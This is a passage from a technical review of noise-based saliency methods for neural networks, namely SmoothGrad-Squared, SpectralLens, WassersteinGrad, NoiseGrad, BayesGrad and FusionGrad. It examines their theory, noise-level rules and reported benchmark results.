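Much of the frequency account holds. The band-pass result for the mean gradient is exact, and their first equation, which covers that case, is correct. Differentiation also amplifies fast waves in the squared map by a factor of $k^2$. Squared maps at different noise levels can still contradict each other, though not for the reason given. At an image where $\cos(20b) = 0$ and $a$ is still 0, the squared map is (4, 0) without noise and (3.7, 50) at $\sigma = 0.15$. The added noise raises the fast pixel's score, whereas the formula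 predicts a decrease.

More noise does not remove high frequencies from SmoothGrad-Squared maps. If those maps look smoother at high noise levels, the cause must be something else. The average of squared gradients over many noisy copies has less sampling error relative to its size than the average of signed gradients, and heavy noise also changes which features the network responds to.

### Choosing a level or averaging over all of them

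Mehrpanah and colleagues offer two ways to avoid choosing the noise level by hand. One is to pick the level whose frequency band best matches the classifier's spectrum by cosine similarity. Nobody can compute the spectrum of a real network, but by their formula the similarity is proportional to $\sigma^{5/2}$ times the expected squared gradient, which SmoothGrad-Squared estimates. The user computes this product at many noise levels and picks the level where it is highest. The user can do this for a dataset, an image or a single pixel.

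This derivation depends on the faulty formula. With the correct mean square of a sine wave, the product keeps growing with $\sigma$, so there is no best level. The exponent also seems to be off by one, because the calculation omits the height of the spectrum of $\sqrt{p}$, which is proportional to $\sigma$. With that height included, the paper's own formula would give a multiplier of $\sigma^{3/2}$. Any maximum the procedure finds in a real network is the level beyond which the squared gradients shrink faster than $\sigma^{-5/2}$. That level may be a useful rule of thumb, but it is not identified as the one that extracts the most information about the classifier.

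The other proposal, SpectralLens, averages the SmoothGrad-Squared maps over noise levels drawn uniformly from zero up to the entropy limit. This makes sense without spectral theory, because drawing a random noise level and then random noise is the same as drawing from one mixed distribution, with many small disturbances and some large ones. The map no longer depends on a single $\sigma$, but still depends on the upper limit and on how often each level is drawn. For a very fast wave, almost every level gives the same mean square, so averaging over levels will not reduce the dominance of steep ripples.

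A companion map called ArgLens shows, for each pixel, the noise level at which its mean squared gradient is highest. Mehrpanah and colleagues read a low level as a sign that the pixel's score comes from fast, fragile variation. The sine wave does not support this reading. Its frequency is the same everywhere, but ArgLens would show zero noise where the wave is steepest and the maximum noise level where it is flat.

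They evaluated both remedies with deletion and insertion scores on 10,000 ImageNet images. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and takes the area under the curve of the class probability, so a low score is good. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. The deletion scores were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 10% noise | 0.179 | 0.213 |
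| SmoothGrad-Squared, 10% noise | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, level chosen per image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

The stated uncertainties are between 0.007 and 0.011. On ResNet-50, the plain 10 per cent rule did better than either remedy. On ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, both remedies clearly improved the score, and choosing the level per image also raised the insertion score from 0.375 to 0.412. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and uses no gradients, also reached 0.412, but its deletion score of 0.298 was much worse. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that choosing the level per image also helped on Food-101, which they attribute to the method's ability to adapt to the dataset.

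These results suggest that the best noise level differs between networks, which is a good reason not to copy 10 per cent from one to another. They do not confirm the theory behind the remedies, since the remedy derived from the matching argument came last among the four on ResNet-50. The comparison with signed SmoothGrad is even weaker evidence, because Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked the signed maps by the negative of the gradient. They did this because a minus sign appears in their frequency formula, but that sign is part of the formula for the gradient and gives no reason to reverse the ranking.

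### Complexity and faithfulness

In a companion paper, Mehrpanah and colleagues treat smoothing as a trade-off between a simpler saliency map and faithfulness to the network. A post-hoc method such as SmoothGrad explains a smoother surrogate instead of the original network, and the simpler the surrogate's map, the further it may be from that network. They measure complexity by expected frequency, their score for how grainy the map is. They call the loss of faithfulness the explanation gap and define it as the difference in expected frequency between the original network and the surrogate.

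SmoothGrad makes the map less complex but the gap larger. An alternative is to train the network with a smooth activation function such as softplus, so that the plain gradient map needs less or no smoothing afterwards. Like training on noisy images, this produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who must explain one already in use.

The idea of a surrogate fits SmoothGrad exactly, because SmoothGrad's limit is the gradient of the blurred score. But part of the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness follows from how the two are defined. Complexity is a map's expected frequency, and faithfulness is measured by the explanation gap, the difference in expected frequency before and after smoothing. If smoothing lowers the expected frequency from 0.39 to 0.25, the gap is 0.14, and any further reduction in complexity must increase the gap by the same amount. The gap can also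 be zero for completely different maps, since one may highlight the dog and the other the lawn with equally fine grain. The explanation gap is useful for measuring how much detail a method has removed, but it does not show whether that detail mattered to the network.

Noise in the image acts directly on rapid changes in the gradient as pixel values change, not on the differences between neighbouring pixels that people see as grain. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the two tend to occur together in practice, and the theorem in the companion paper links them at high frequencies under its assumptions. The link isn't universal. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* found a visible grid of patches in maps for a ViT-B/16, even after averaging over 20 copies with 10 per cent noise. The network converts each patch into a token with a fixed linear operation. Like a convolution with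 stride 2, this operation leaves a pattern that averaging can't remove at any noise level.

### Attributions that move sideways

Noise can also create spatial blur. Essafouri and colleagues argue that input noise moves the bright areas of a map as well as changing the brightness of each point. Averaging the maps pixel by pixel then smears a sharp feature over all the places where it appeared.

Noise can make the explanation less local through max-pooling, because it can change which unit in a block receives the gradient. In a late layer, this can move the gradient a long way in the image. For a 224 × 224 image, the input to the last pooling layer of VGG16 has 14 × 14 positions, so a shift by one position corresponds to 16 pixels. Averaging over such shifts also softens the checkerboard patterns of max-pooling, so it can be useful in one layer but lose detail in another.

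Their main argument concerns attention layers, in which every token (a patch of the image, for example) takes in information from the others according to a matrix of weights $A$. One part of the gradient that flows back to the input of the layer is

$$A^\top \Delta\, W_V^\top$$

where $\Delta$ is the gradient arriving from later layers and $W_V$ a learned weight matrix. If noise changes which tokens receive most of the attention, the gradient goes to other parts of the image. Essafouri and colleagues cite a proof that no fixed bound limits how strongly the output of standard attention can react to its input. They also draw on a model of tokens as interacting particles, which can settle into different clusters after small disturbances.

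They describe this part of their work as diagnostic rather than formal, and it is best read that way, because the lack of a bound for all possible inputs does not show that attention in a trained network jumps under 15 per cent noise on a photograph. Measurements are needed to show whether it does.

Essafouri and colleagues made all their measurements on weather forecasts. The network, which combines convolution and attention, predicts the weather over France one hour ahead on a grid with points about 2.5 kilometres apart. They attributed its rainfall forecast for the Paris area to the high-altitude wind field and added noise only to that field. At noise levels below 0.4, the forecast error grew by less than 1 per cent, but the centre of mass of the attribution map moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, or about four to six grid points. When the network used its own output to forecast five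 hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 kilometres.

This is good evidence that, at least for this network, the map can shift even when the prediction barely changes. It does not show how often this happens in image classifiers, and Essafouri and colleagues say that pixelwise averaging works well on images. Wind fields are smooth, so adding independent noise at every grid point creates a field that no weather could produce, and the shifts may be partly a response to such inputs.

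The proposed remedy, WassersteinGrad, averages positions instead of brightness. It takes the absolute values of each noisy map and scales them to add up to 1. It then looks for the map that can be turned into all the noisy maps by moving brightness as little as possible in total, with each amount moved weighted by the square of the distance. Suppose three noisy maps each have a single bright point, at positions 10, 12 and 14. Averaging them pixel by pixel gives three points, each a third as bright, while WassersteinGrad gives one point at 12, with some blur from its fast approximate algorithm.

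WassersteinGrad suits a single feature whose apparent position shifts with the noise, but it can mislead when noise makes the network switch between two real features. If half of the maps highlight position 10 and the other half position 14, WassersteinGrad highlights position 12, which is not highlighted in any of the maps. For a classifier that relies on either eye of an animal, it could highlight the nose. The pixelwise average would show both eyes, each at half brightness.

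On 100 episodes of heavy rain, WassersteinGrad's maps changed far less than SmoothGrad's when the input changed slightly. For one-hour forecasts, a measure of change in the spatial pattern was about 21 times lower. The gain in faithfulness was much smaller, with ROAD scores for five-hour forecasts of 0.762 for WassersteinGrad and 0.757 for SmoothGrad and standard errors of about 0.016. WassersteinGrad took about twice as long to compute. It also started from absolute values of the gradients, while SmoothGrad averaged signed gradients, which may explain some of the difference.

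Whether the smear in a SmoothGrad map is an error depends on what the map is meant to describe. The pixelwise average is the exact gradient of the blurred score, so if the network is sensitive to different pixels at different points in the neighbourhood, the map should be spread out. The same map is too broad to show where the network is sensitive in the original image alone, and lowering the noise level may be a simpler remedy than using a different kind of average.

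## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the network

NoiseGrad averages gradients over copies of the network with noise added to their weights, whereas SmoothGrad keeps the network fixed and adds noise to the image. NoiseGrad's input is always the clean photograph, so no pixel leaves its valid range. However, every gradient in the average comes from a slightly altered network rather than the one the user wants to explain.

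### The algorithm

NoiseGrad needs a trained network with weights $w$, an image $x$, a class, a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of networks $M$.

1. For every weight $w_j$, draw a factor $\eta_j$ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and replace the weight by $\eta_j w_j$.
2. Compute the map of $x$ with the altered network.
3. Restore the original weights, repeat with fresh factors until there are $M$ maps, and average them.

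$$\hat{M}_{NG}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g(x;\, w \odot \eta_i)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a weight of 0.5 typically changes by 0.1 and a weight of 0.01 by 0.002, while a weight of zero never changes. The noise therefore scales with the weights in each layer without further settings.

Bykov and colleagues also apply NoiseGrad to feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. SmoothGrad does not apply here because there is no starting photograph to add noise to. With NoiseGrad, the search maximises the unit's average activation over the noisy networks.

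As with SmoothGrad, the average of signed gradients approaches the gradient of a single function as the number of samples grows. That function is the score averaged over the noisy networks:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\nabla_x f(x;\, w \odot \eta)\right] = \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[f(x;\, w \odot \eta)\right]$$

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any distribution of weights. The theorem covers the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and, for ReLU networks, the gradient multiplied by the image. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, except where some network has a kink exactly at $x$, and for almost every image such networks have probability zero. A user can therefore explain the averaged network without holding all its members in memory at once.

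The average gradient no longer equals the gradient of the average output if the user takes absolute values before averaging. If the output is a logit, the averaged map is the gradient of the mean logit, whereas a Bayesian prediction averages probabilities.

### Dropout came first

BayesGrad used this kind of randomness to explain networks in 2018, although Bykov and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no use before their own. BayesGrad relies on dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero. When dropout is left on after training, each pass uses a different subset of the network's units.

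Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018) applied this to networks that classify molecules in *BayesGrad*. They had reason to avoid input noise, because adding a random number to a carbon atom's features gives features that no atom has. They scored each atom by the length of the gradient with respect to its features, averaged over 100 dropout samples.

The BayesGrad paper tested the method on networks trained to recognise molecules that contain a pyridine ring, checking whether the ring's atoms ranked highest. It used 30 networks trained on random subsets of 1,000 compounds and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The plain gradient scored 0.506, SmoothGrad 0.514 and BayesGrad 0.544. Adding input noise to BayesGrad lowered its score to 0.536. The standard deviation across networks was 0.044 for the plain gradient and 0.019 for BayesGrad. The gain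 in score is modest and rests on 28 test molecules, but the test had a known right answer.

Two studies of image classifiers found less benefit from plain averaging. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (*How Much Can I Trust You?*, 2020) drew 100 dropout samples per image and computed a map for each with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the layers. On handwritten digits, the median of these maps was hardly distinguishable from the ordinary map. Low percentiles were more useful. A pixel with a positive score at the 5th percentile is positive in 95 per cent of the sampled maps, and in a deletion test the low-percentile maps identified the most important pixels better than the ordinary map did.

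*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, which appeared two months after the first version of NoiseGrad, measured how well saliency maps located digits pasted onto photographs. Averaging lowered the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, from 0.535 for the ordinary dropout network's map to 0.512, or to 0.503 with a different way of sampling weights. The share of positive relevance on the digit hardly changed in either case. On images of cancer tissue, the average map scored slightly higher than the ordinary one, 0.664 against 0.653, but the scores of individual images varied by 0.17.

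NoiseGrad later clearly improved localisation on the same kind of digit images. The earlier experiments used relevance propagation, which may leave less noise for averaging to remove than plain gradients do. The network was also trained with dropout noise and tolerates it, unlike the noise that NoiseGrad adds. This is despite dropout noise being larger. Removing half the units and doubling the rest gives each unit a relative standard deviation of 1, five times that of a weight under NoiseGrad at $\sigma = 0.2$.

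### The Bayesian reading

Training ends with one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data almost as well. Bayesian statistics gives every set a probability, the posterior, which combines its fit to the data with a prior belief about plausible weights. A tempered posterior adds a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto e^{-U(w)/T}, \qquad U(w) = -\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w) - \log p(w)$$

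where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, with images $x_n$ and labels $y_n$, and $p(w)$ is the prior. At $T = 1$ this is Bayes's rule. At $T = 5$ every training image counts as only a fifth of an image, so the distribution spreads to weights that fit the data less well.

Bykov and colleagues describe NoiseGrad as a crude way to sample from such a posterior with $T$ above 1. They cite Wenzel, Roth and colleagues' *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) for the idea of tempering, but its results favour cooling, which means setting $T$ below 1. A 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 predicted best with $T$ below 0.1, and a text classifier did best with $T$ between about 0.01 and 0.2. This finding is disputed. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that predictions are near their best without cooling and attributes most of the effect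 to data augmentation. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that cooling helps when the ordinary posterior underfits the data.

NoiseGrad aims for better maps, not better predictions, so none of this refutes it. But neither side of the dispute gives a reason to raise the posterior's temperature above 1, so NoiseGrad's choice of temperature has to be justified by the quality of its maps.

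The multiplicative noise is a further departure from the posterior. A standard approximation, named after Laplace, treats $U$ as a quadratic bowl around the trained weights. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ there, the tempered posterior is a normal distribution with covariance $T H^{-1}$. For millions of weights $H$ is too large to store. The diagonal version keeps only the curvature of each weight by itself, and KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) also keeps correlations within each layer in compressed form. The standard deviations for weight $j$ are then

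$$\text{diagonal Laplace: } \sqrt{T/H_{jj}}, \qquad \text{NoiseGrad: } \sigma |w_j|$$

NoiseGrad's noise matches the posterior's uncertainty only if the curvature for each weight is inversely proportional to the square of that weight, and nothing in training guarantees this. An example is a linear regression on two pixels that vary equally and independently in the data, with a prior that treats them alike. The data determine both weights equally well, so the posterior gives them the same uncertainty. If the weights are 2 and 0.1, NoiseGrad at $\sigma = 0.2$ gives them noise with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.02.

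*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) shows that only the log-uniform prior, under which every order of magnitude is equally plausible for a weight, suits multiplicative noise. Under this prior, a fixed noise level limits how many significant digits of each weight the data can determine. However, this result concerns networks trained with the noise, while NoiseGrad adds it after training.

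Bykov and colleagues compared NoiseGrad with both Laplace approximations. On a one-dimensional regression problem with 250 training points, they tuned the three methods to similar test errors and found similar bands of uncertainty, though NoiseGrad's were somewhat less precise. They also compared the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They set NoiseGrad to $\sigma = 0.1$ and tuned the other two methods to match its average performance on test images. The three methods' maps of two example images differed only slightly, and their localisation scores were comparable.

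Three differently shaped distributions of weights give nearly the same map, which supports using the noise that takes less compute. This is weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation, because any moderate disturbance might produce that map, in which case the posterior would play no part in the result. A useful control would be noise that is clearly wrong by Bayesian standards but causes the same loss of accuracy, such as noise with its factors shuffled so that the best-determined weights get the most.

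### Setting the noise level by accuracy

No natural range exists for weights as it does for pixel values, so a rule like "10 to 20 per cent of the range" is not available. Bykov and colleagues instead increase the noise until the classifier has lost about 5 per cent of its advantage over guessing. With $ACC(\sigma)$ for the accuracy at noise level $\sigma$, the relative accuracy drop is

$$AD(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{ACC(\sigma) - ACC(\infty)}{ACC(0) - ACC(\infty)}$$

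where $ACC(\infty)$ is the chance level. Their nine-layer ResNet classified 98.5 per cent of the pasted digits correctly, and chance is 10 per cent for ten classes. A drop of 0.05 therefore means an accuracy of $10 + 0.95 \times 88.5$, or 94.1 per cent. That sounds mild, but the error rate rises from 1.5 to 5.9 per cent, almost fourfold.

The rule's advantage over SmoothGrad's is that it is based on the noise's effect on the network, so the same 5 per cent can correspond to different values of $\sigma$ in different architectures. In one set of example maps of digits, noise levels between 0.2 and 0.4 looked best. Beyond 0.4, the networks stopped working and the maps became noisy again.

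The 5 per cent figure is empirical. Bykov and colleagues plotted localisation against the accuracy drop for several architectures, using 200 test images, and found that localisation generally rose until the drop reached about 5 per cent and then fell. They chose the noise level using localisation scores on the pasted digits and then reported localisation on the same dataset, so those scores slightly overstate the method's performance. The rule also needs labelled images and roughly balanced classes. It controls average accuracy over the whole test set, so nearly all the noisy networks may still classify an easy image correctly, while half of them may name another class for a hard one.

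### The number of networks and the cost

Bykov and colleagues saw no further change beyond 25 networks in example maps from PASCAL VOC, and they recommend using 25 to 50. As with SmoothGrad, a map that looks stable may still contain sampling error. With 25 networks, this error is 20 per cent of the standard deviation of a single map.

Each sample costs more than in SmoothGrad because a network has more weights than an image has pixels. If one map takes time $E$ and one random number takes time $F$, then $n$ samples cost

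$$\text{SmoothGrad: } n(E + dF), \qquad \text{NoiseGrad: } n(E + PF)$$

for $d$ input values and $P$ weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, 78 times the number of values in its input image. With 100 samples on a graphics processor, Bykov and colleagues measured NoiseGrad at roughly 7.5 times SmoothGrad's running time for plain gradients and twice for Integrated Gradients, where each map takes longer. On an ordinary processor, computing the maps dominated and the two methods took about the same time.

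Someone making saliency maps for many images can save most of the extra computation by drawing 50 noisy networks once and reusing them for every image. All the maps then share the same random errors, which makes comparisons between images steadier. However, an accidental feature of those 50 networks will recur across maps and may look like a finding.

### Moving the image and moving the boundary

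Bykov and colleagues expect weight noise to work like image noise because the two have what their abstract calls a "dual relationship". An image can come closer to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, if either the image or the boundary moves. This is obviously true geometrically, but the two kinds of noise differ even in the arithmetic of a single unit.

A unit computes $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Adding independent noise to the pixels, or multiplying the weights by noisy factors, gives $z$ the variance

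$$\text{image noise: } \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2, \qquad \text{weight noise: } \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

A pixel with the value zero contributes nothing to the second sum, however large its weight. If digits are shown on a black background coded as 0, weight noise in the first layer therefore changes $z$ only through the digit's pixels. Photographs are usually rescaled to make zero the average colour, so mid-tone regions add almost no noise to $z$, while bright and dark regions add a lot. The derivative with respect to a zero-valued pixel is still noisy, because the derivative of $z$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i\eta_i$ whatever the value of $x_i$.

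The true counterpart of NoiseGrad's weight noise is multiplicative noise on the input. Multiplying $x_i$ by a random factor $\eta_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ is the same as adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma|x_i|$ (*Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, 2026), and the product $w_i x_i \eta_i$ is the same whether the factor is applied to the weight or the input. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (2024) checked this in a random network with 2,000 hidden units and found that noise proportional to the weights and noise proportional to each layer's inputs gave similar output distributions.

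Even then, image noise and weight noise have different effects when several units share a pixel. Noise in a pixel reaches all of them, but each unit has its own weight on that pixel and so its own weight noise. In the contrast detector $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ with two equal, non-zero pixels, image noise always leaves exactly one unit on. Weight noise makes the two units' inputs independent, so both units are on in a quarter of the networks and neither is on in another quarter. NoiseGrad therefore samples different functions, some of which no longer detect contrast, whereas SmoothGrad samples different points of one function.

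The two averages also differ for a single ReLU. Write $s$ for the standard deviation of $z$ under weight noise and $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, the derivative of $\Phi$. The exact NoiseGrad score of pixel $i$ is

$$w_i\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{s}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2 w_i^2 x_i}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{z}{s}\right)$$

The first term has the same form as in SmoothGrad, a weight times the probability that the unit is on. The second has no counterpart in SmoothGrad and reflects a property of the noise. Brightening a pixel increases the noise in $z$, and more noise raises the average output of a ReLU, so every pixel with a positive value and a non-zero weight gets a positive addition, even if its weight is negative. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ at (0.61, 0.60) with $\sigma = 0.2$, the NoiseGrad map is (0.58, −0.47), while image noise that gives $z$ the same spread would produce (0.52,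 −0.52). NoiseGrad still smooths the kink. At (0.60, 0.61) its map is (0.53, −0.42), although the plain gradient has jumped from (1, −1) to (0, 0).

### Where noise only adds error

For a linear classifier, every SmoothGrad sample equals the weights exactly. Each NoiseGrad sample is $w_i\eta_i$, which varies around the correct value $w_i$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma|w_i|$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, averaging over 50 networks still leaves an error of about 3 per cent in every pixel, so the map is less accurate than a single gradient of the original network.

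Bykov and colleagues saw something similar in a small classifier with two inputs. Where the plain gradient was constant, SmoothGrad's gradients were constant too, but NoiseGrad's differed slightly from point to point.

The scatter can grow quickly with depth because errors in successive weights multiply. Take a chain of 18 single weights, $f(x) = w_{18} \cdots w_2 w_1 x$. Each factor has a mean of 1 and a mean square of $1 + \sigma^2$, so the relative variance of the gradient is

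$$(1 + \sigma^2)^{18} - 1 = 1.04^{18} - 1 \approx 1.03$$

and its relative spread is about 1.0, as large as the gradient itself. The distribution is also lopsided. The mean is correct, but half of the noisy chains give less than about 0.7 times the true gradient, and a few very large ones make up the difference. An average of 50 such chains is about as informative as an average of 25 chains weighted equally would be.

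This effect is weaker in real networks because their layers are wide. The gradient is a sum over many paths, and independent errors in different paths partly cancel. With one hidden layer, every path contains two noisy weights, which give its contribution a relative spread of 0.29. If 100 paths contribute equally, the relative spread of their sum is 0.029. Skip connections also reduce the effect, since many paths in a ResNet-18 pass through far fewer than 18 weighted layers.

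Width reduces the relative error much less when the paths' contributions have opposite signs. Suppose that 51 of the 100 paths contribute 1 and the other 49 contribute −1. The true gradient is 2, but the noise has a standard deviation of 2.9, so the gradient of a single noisy network often has the wrong sign. Convolutions also limit how much of the noise cancels, because they use the same weight at every position of the image, so one noise draw produces the same relative error everywhere. How far these effects offset each other in a trained network has to be measured. Recording the spread of each pixel's derivative over the $M$ networks requires no extra gradient computations and gives the sampling error of the map.

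### Does the signal come from the decision boundary?

Bykov and colleagues added noise to the weights both to smooth the gradient and to sample it near the decision boundary. They noticed that SmoothGrad works best at noise levels high enough to lower a classifier's accuracy, which means some noisy copies of the image cross the boundary. They suggest that the classifier is steepest there and that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting these steep gradients. NoiseGrad would do the same by moving the boundary of some networks close to the image.

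Whether this can work depends on which output the map differentiates. For two classes, a sigmoid turns a logit $z$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 on the boundary, where $p = 0.5$, and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, about 25 times smaller. If one noisy network in 20 puts the image on the boundary, the other 19 are 99 per cent confident, and all 20 have logit gradients of the same size, then the borderline network supplies 57 per cent of the total. So the hypothesis is quite plausible for a map of probabilities.

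The gradient of a logit has no such factor. In a map of logits, the borderline network in this example supplies 5 per cent, the same as any other. The classifiers that Bykov and colleagues trained on the pasted digits end in a linear layer, so their outputs are logits, and the steepness of the sigmoid cannot explain the improvement in those maps. The logit itself might be steeper near the boundary, but that would depend on the particular trained networks and would need to be shown.

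BayesGrad provides a little evidence that averaging can help without a sigmoid. Akita and colleagues took the gradient before the sigmoid because taking it afterwards gave worse maps, and averaging over noisy networks still improved the ranking of the atoms.

The peak in localisation at a 5 per cent accuracy drop fits the hypothesis, but ordinary smoothing could also explain it. More noise removes more of the gradient's fluctuation until the networks begin to fail, and that alone would produce a peak somewhere. A direct test would be to sort the $M$ networks by the difference between their top two logits for the image and average the gradients of each group separately. If the decision boundary matters, a few networks near it should give a better map than the same number of confident ones.

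A positive result would be a problem for NoiseGrad as an explanation. If the original network gives "gazelle" a probability of 99 per cent, the map would mostly describe altered networks that barely favour any class. One can defend this for a saturated classifier, because it may be more useful to know what would change the prediction. Integrated Gradients also uses points away from the original image, where gradients can be larger, but it computes all of them on the original network.

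### Which network the map explains

The noise changes each weight only slightly, but these changes add up to a large shift in the network as a whole. Unless a few weights dominate, the distance between the noisy and original weight vectors is almost exactly $\sigma$ times the length of the original vector. At $\sigma = 0.2$, every network in the average is about 20 per cent of that length away from the original. The noisy networks therefore form a shell around the original network, as SmoothGrad's noisy images do around the photograph.

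The rule for setting the noise makes each noisy network a slightly worse classifier, but their average is not necessarily worse. In a deep network without ReLUs, the noise multiplies the weights along each path by independent factors with mean 1, so the averaged function equals the original exactly, even though each noisy network's function differs from it. With ReLUs, the average differs from the original only to the extent that the noise switches units on or off. A user can measure this difference by comparing the noisy networks' average logits with the original logits on a set of images. If the averaged network makes different predictions, its saliency map is a poor guide to the original network.

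This defence depends on keeping the signs of the gradients. Suppose a network has the output $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + b$, where the pixels $a$ and $b$ are positive. Its output does not depend on $a$, but the output of almost every noisy copy does, because the two terms no longer cancel. With $\sigma = 0.2$ on every weight, including those inside the ReLUs, the derivative with respect to $a$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. The average of the signed gradients is (0, 1), which is correct. If the user takes absolute values before averaging, the map is about (1.6, 1), which wrongly ranks $a$ above $b$. BayesGrad has the same weakness because it averages the lengths of gradients.

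Averaging can also merge explanations that have little in common. Bykov and colleagues used dropout to sample copies of one network, then clustered the maps these copies gave for one picture of a pair of trousers. They found seven groups, each stressing different parts of the garment. The mean of all the maps is a correct gradient for the averaged network, but it may not resemble the maps in any of the groups.

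A Bayesian would argue for studying the noisy copies as a group, because the training data do not single out one set of weights. This is reasonable for a researcher who asks what the training data support. It is less convincing for an auditor who has to explain why a deployed classifier rejected a particular image, because that classifier's weights are known exactly. Even for the researcher, noisy copies of a trained network may be poor substitutes for the other networks that training could have produced, because training would have adjusted all of those networks' weights to one another.

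## Noise in the image and the weights together

FusionGrad adds noise to the image and the weights together and averages the resulting gradients. Bykov and colleagues introduced it alongside NoiseGrad and report that it performs best. Their scores support this when the base explanation is the plain gradient, but the margin over NoiseGrad is small on their main dataset and disappears for some networks and for other base explanations.

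### What FusionGrad averages

FusionGrad draws $M$ noise images $\epsilon_j$, as SmoothGrad does, and $N$ sets of weight factors $\eta_i$, as NoiseGrad does. It then computes a gradient for every combination of noisy image and noisy network:

$$\hat{M}_{FG}(x) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g(x + \epsilon_j;\, w \odot \eta_i)$$

The original paper gives the same double sum but describes $N$ as the number of images and $M$ as the number of networks. This mistake makes no difference at the recommended setting of 10 images and 10 networks. The image noise is indexed only by $j$, so every network receives the same 10 noisy images.

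As the number of draws grows, the average of the signed gradients approaches the gradient of the score's average over both kinds of noise. This follows from the results for SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, because taking the derivative before or after either average gives the same result. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) presents all three methods as special cases of one smoothing theorem, in which the image, the weights or both are smoothed.

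Averaging the score over noisy images always smooths its derivative with respect to the image, but averaging it over noisy weights may not. For example, the derivative of the one-pixel network $f(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $a = 0$. NoiseGrad multiplies the network's weight by factors near 1, which doesn't move the jump, so it gives 0 at $a = -0.01$ and 1 at $a = 0.01$, just as the plain gradient does. FusionGrad also adds noise to the image, which smooths the jump. With image noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the two values become 0.46 and 0.54.

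FusionGrad also inherits NoiseGrad's weakness on linear classifiers, where the weight noise only adds error.

### Two rules for the noise levels

The rule in the paper's main text is to find the noise levels that SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad would each use alone, then halve both. The rule in the appendix is to set the image noise at 10 per cent of the pixel range, the lower end of the usual recommendation, then raise the weight noise until the two together reduce the classifier's advantage over guessing by 5 per cent. If SmoothGrad alone would use 20 per cent, the two rules give the same image noise and differ only in the weight noise.

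The appendix rule can fail when the image noise alone lowers accuracy too far. For the nine-layer ResNet, the rule allows accuracy to fall to 94.1 per cent. If the image noise lowers it to 96 per cent, the weight noise may lower it by another 1.9 points, but at 93 per cent the rule leaves no room for weight noise and FusionGrad reduces to SmoothGrad. This could well happen, since SmoothGrad's usual noise levels already lower accuracy.

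Halving both noise levels always gives a usable pair of levels, but it doesn't check how much accuracy is lost when both noises are applied. It also reduces the total noise. Suppose each noise at full strength would give a unit's input a variance of $s^2$. At half strength each contributes $s^2/4$, so together they give $s^2/2$, and the standard deviation is only 71 per cent of what either noise would cause alone at full strength. Dividing both levels by $\sqrt{2}$ would have kept the total the same. A comparison at halved levels therefore both adds a second source of noise and reduces the total noise.

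It is unclear which rule produced the scores on the pasted digits. The main text refers to its own rule, while the appendix describes its version as the one the experiments used. The ImageNet scores come from the halving rule.

### Ten images and ten networks are not a hundred samples

FusionGrad at the recommended setting averages 100 gradients, but they are not independent, because each noisy image appears in 10 of them and so does each noisy network. To see what this does to the sampling error, split the derivative at one pixel into four parts:

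$$g(\epsilon, \eta) = \mu + a(\epsilon) + b(\eta) + c(\epsilon, \eta)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all noise. The image part $a$ is the deviation that a noisy image causes on average over all networks, and the weight part $b$ is the deviation that a noisy network causes on average over all images. The interaction $c$ is the remaining deviation, such as the effect of a unit that switches off only for a particular image in a particular network. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances $V_x$, $V_w$ and $V_{xw}$ add up to the total variance of the derivative.

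Averaging over the grid leaves 10 independent values of $a$, 10 of $b$ and 100 of $c$. The variance of the sampling error is therefore

$$\frac{V_x + V_w}{10} + \frac{V_{xw}}{100}$$

With 100 fresh pairs, each a new noisy image in a new noisy network, it would be

$$\frac{V_x + V_w + V_{xw}}{100}$$

If the interaction is small, the grid has almost ten times the variance of the fresh pairs, and so about three times the error. For a linear classifier, only $V_w$ is nonzero, and the grid's 100 gradients are exactly as accurate as 10 NoiseGrad samples.

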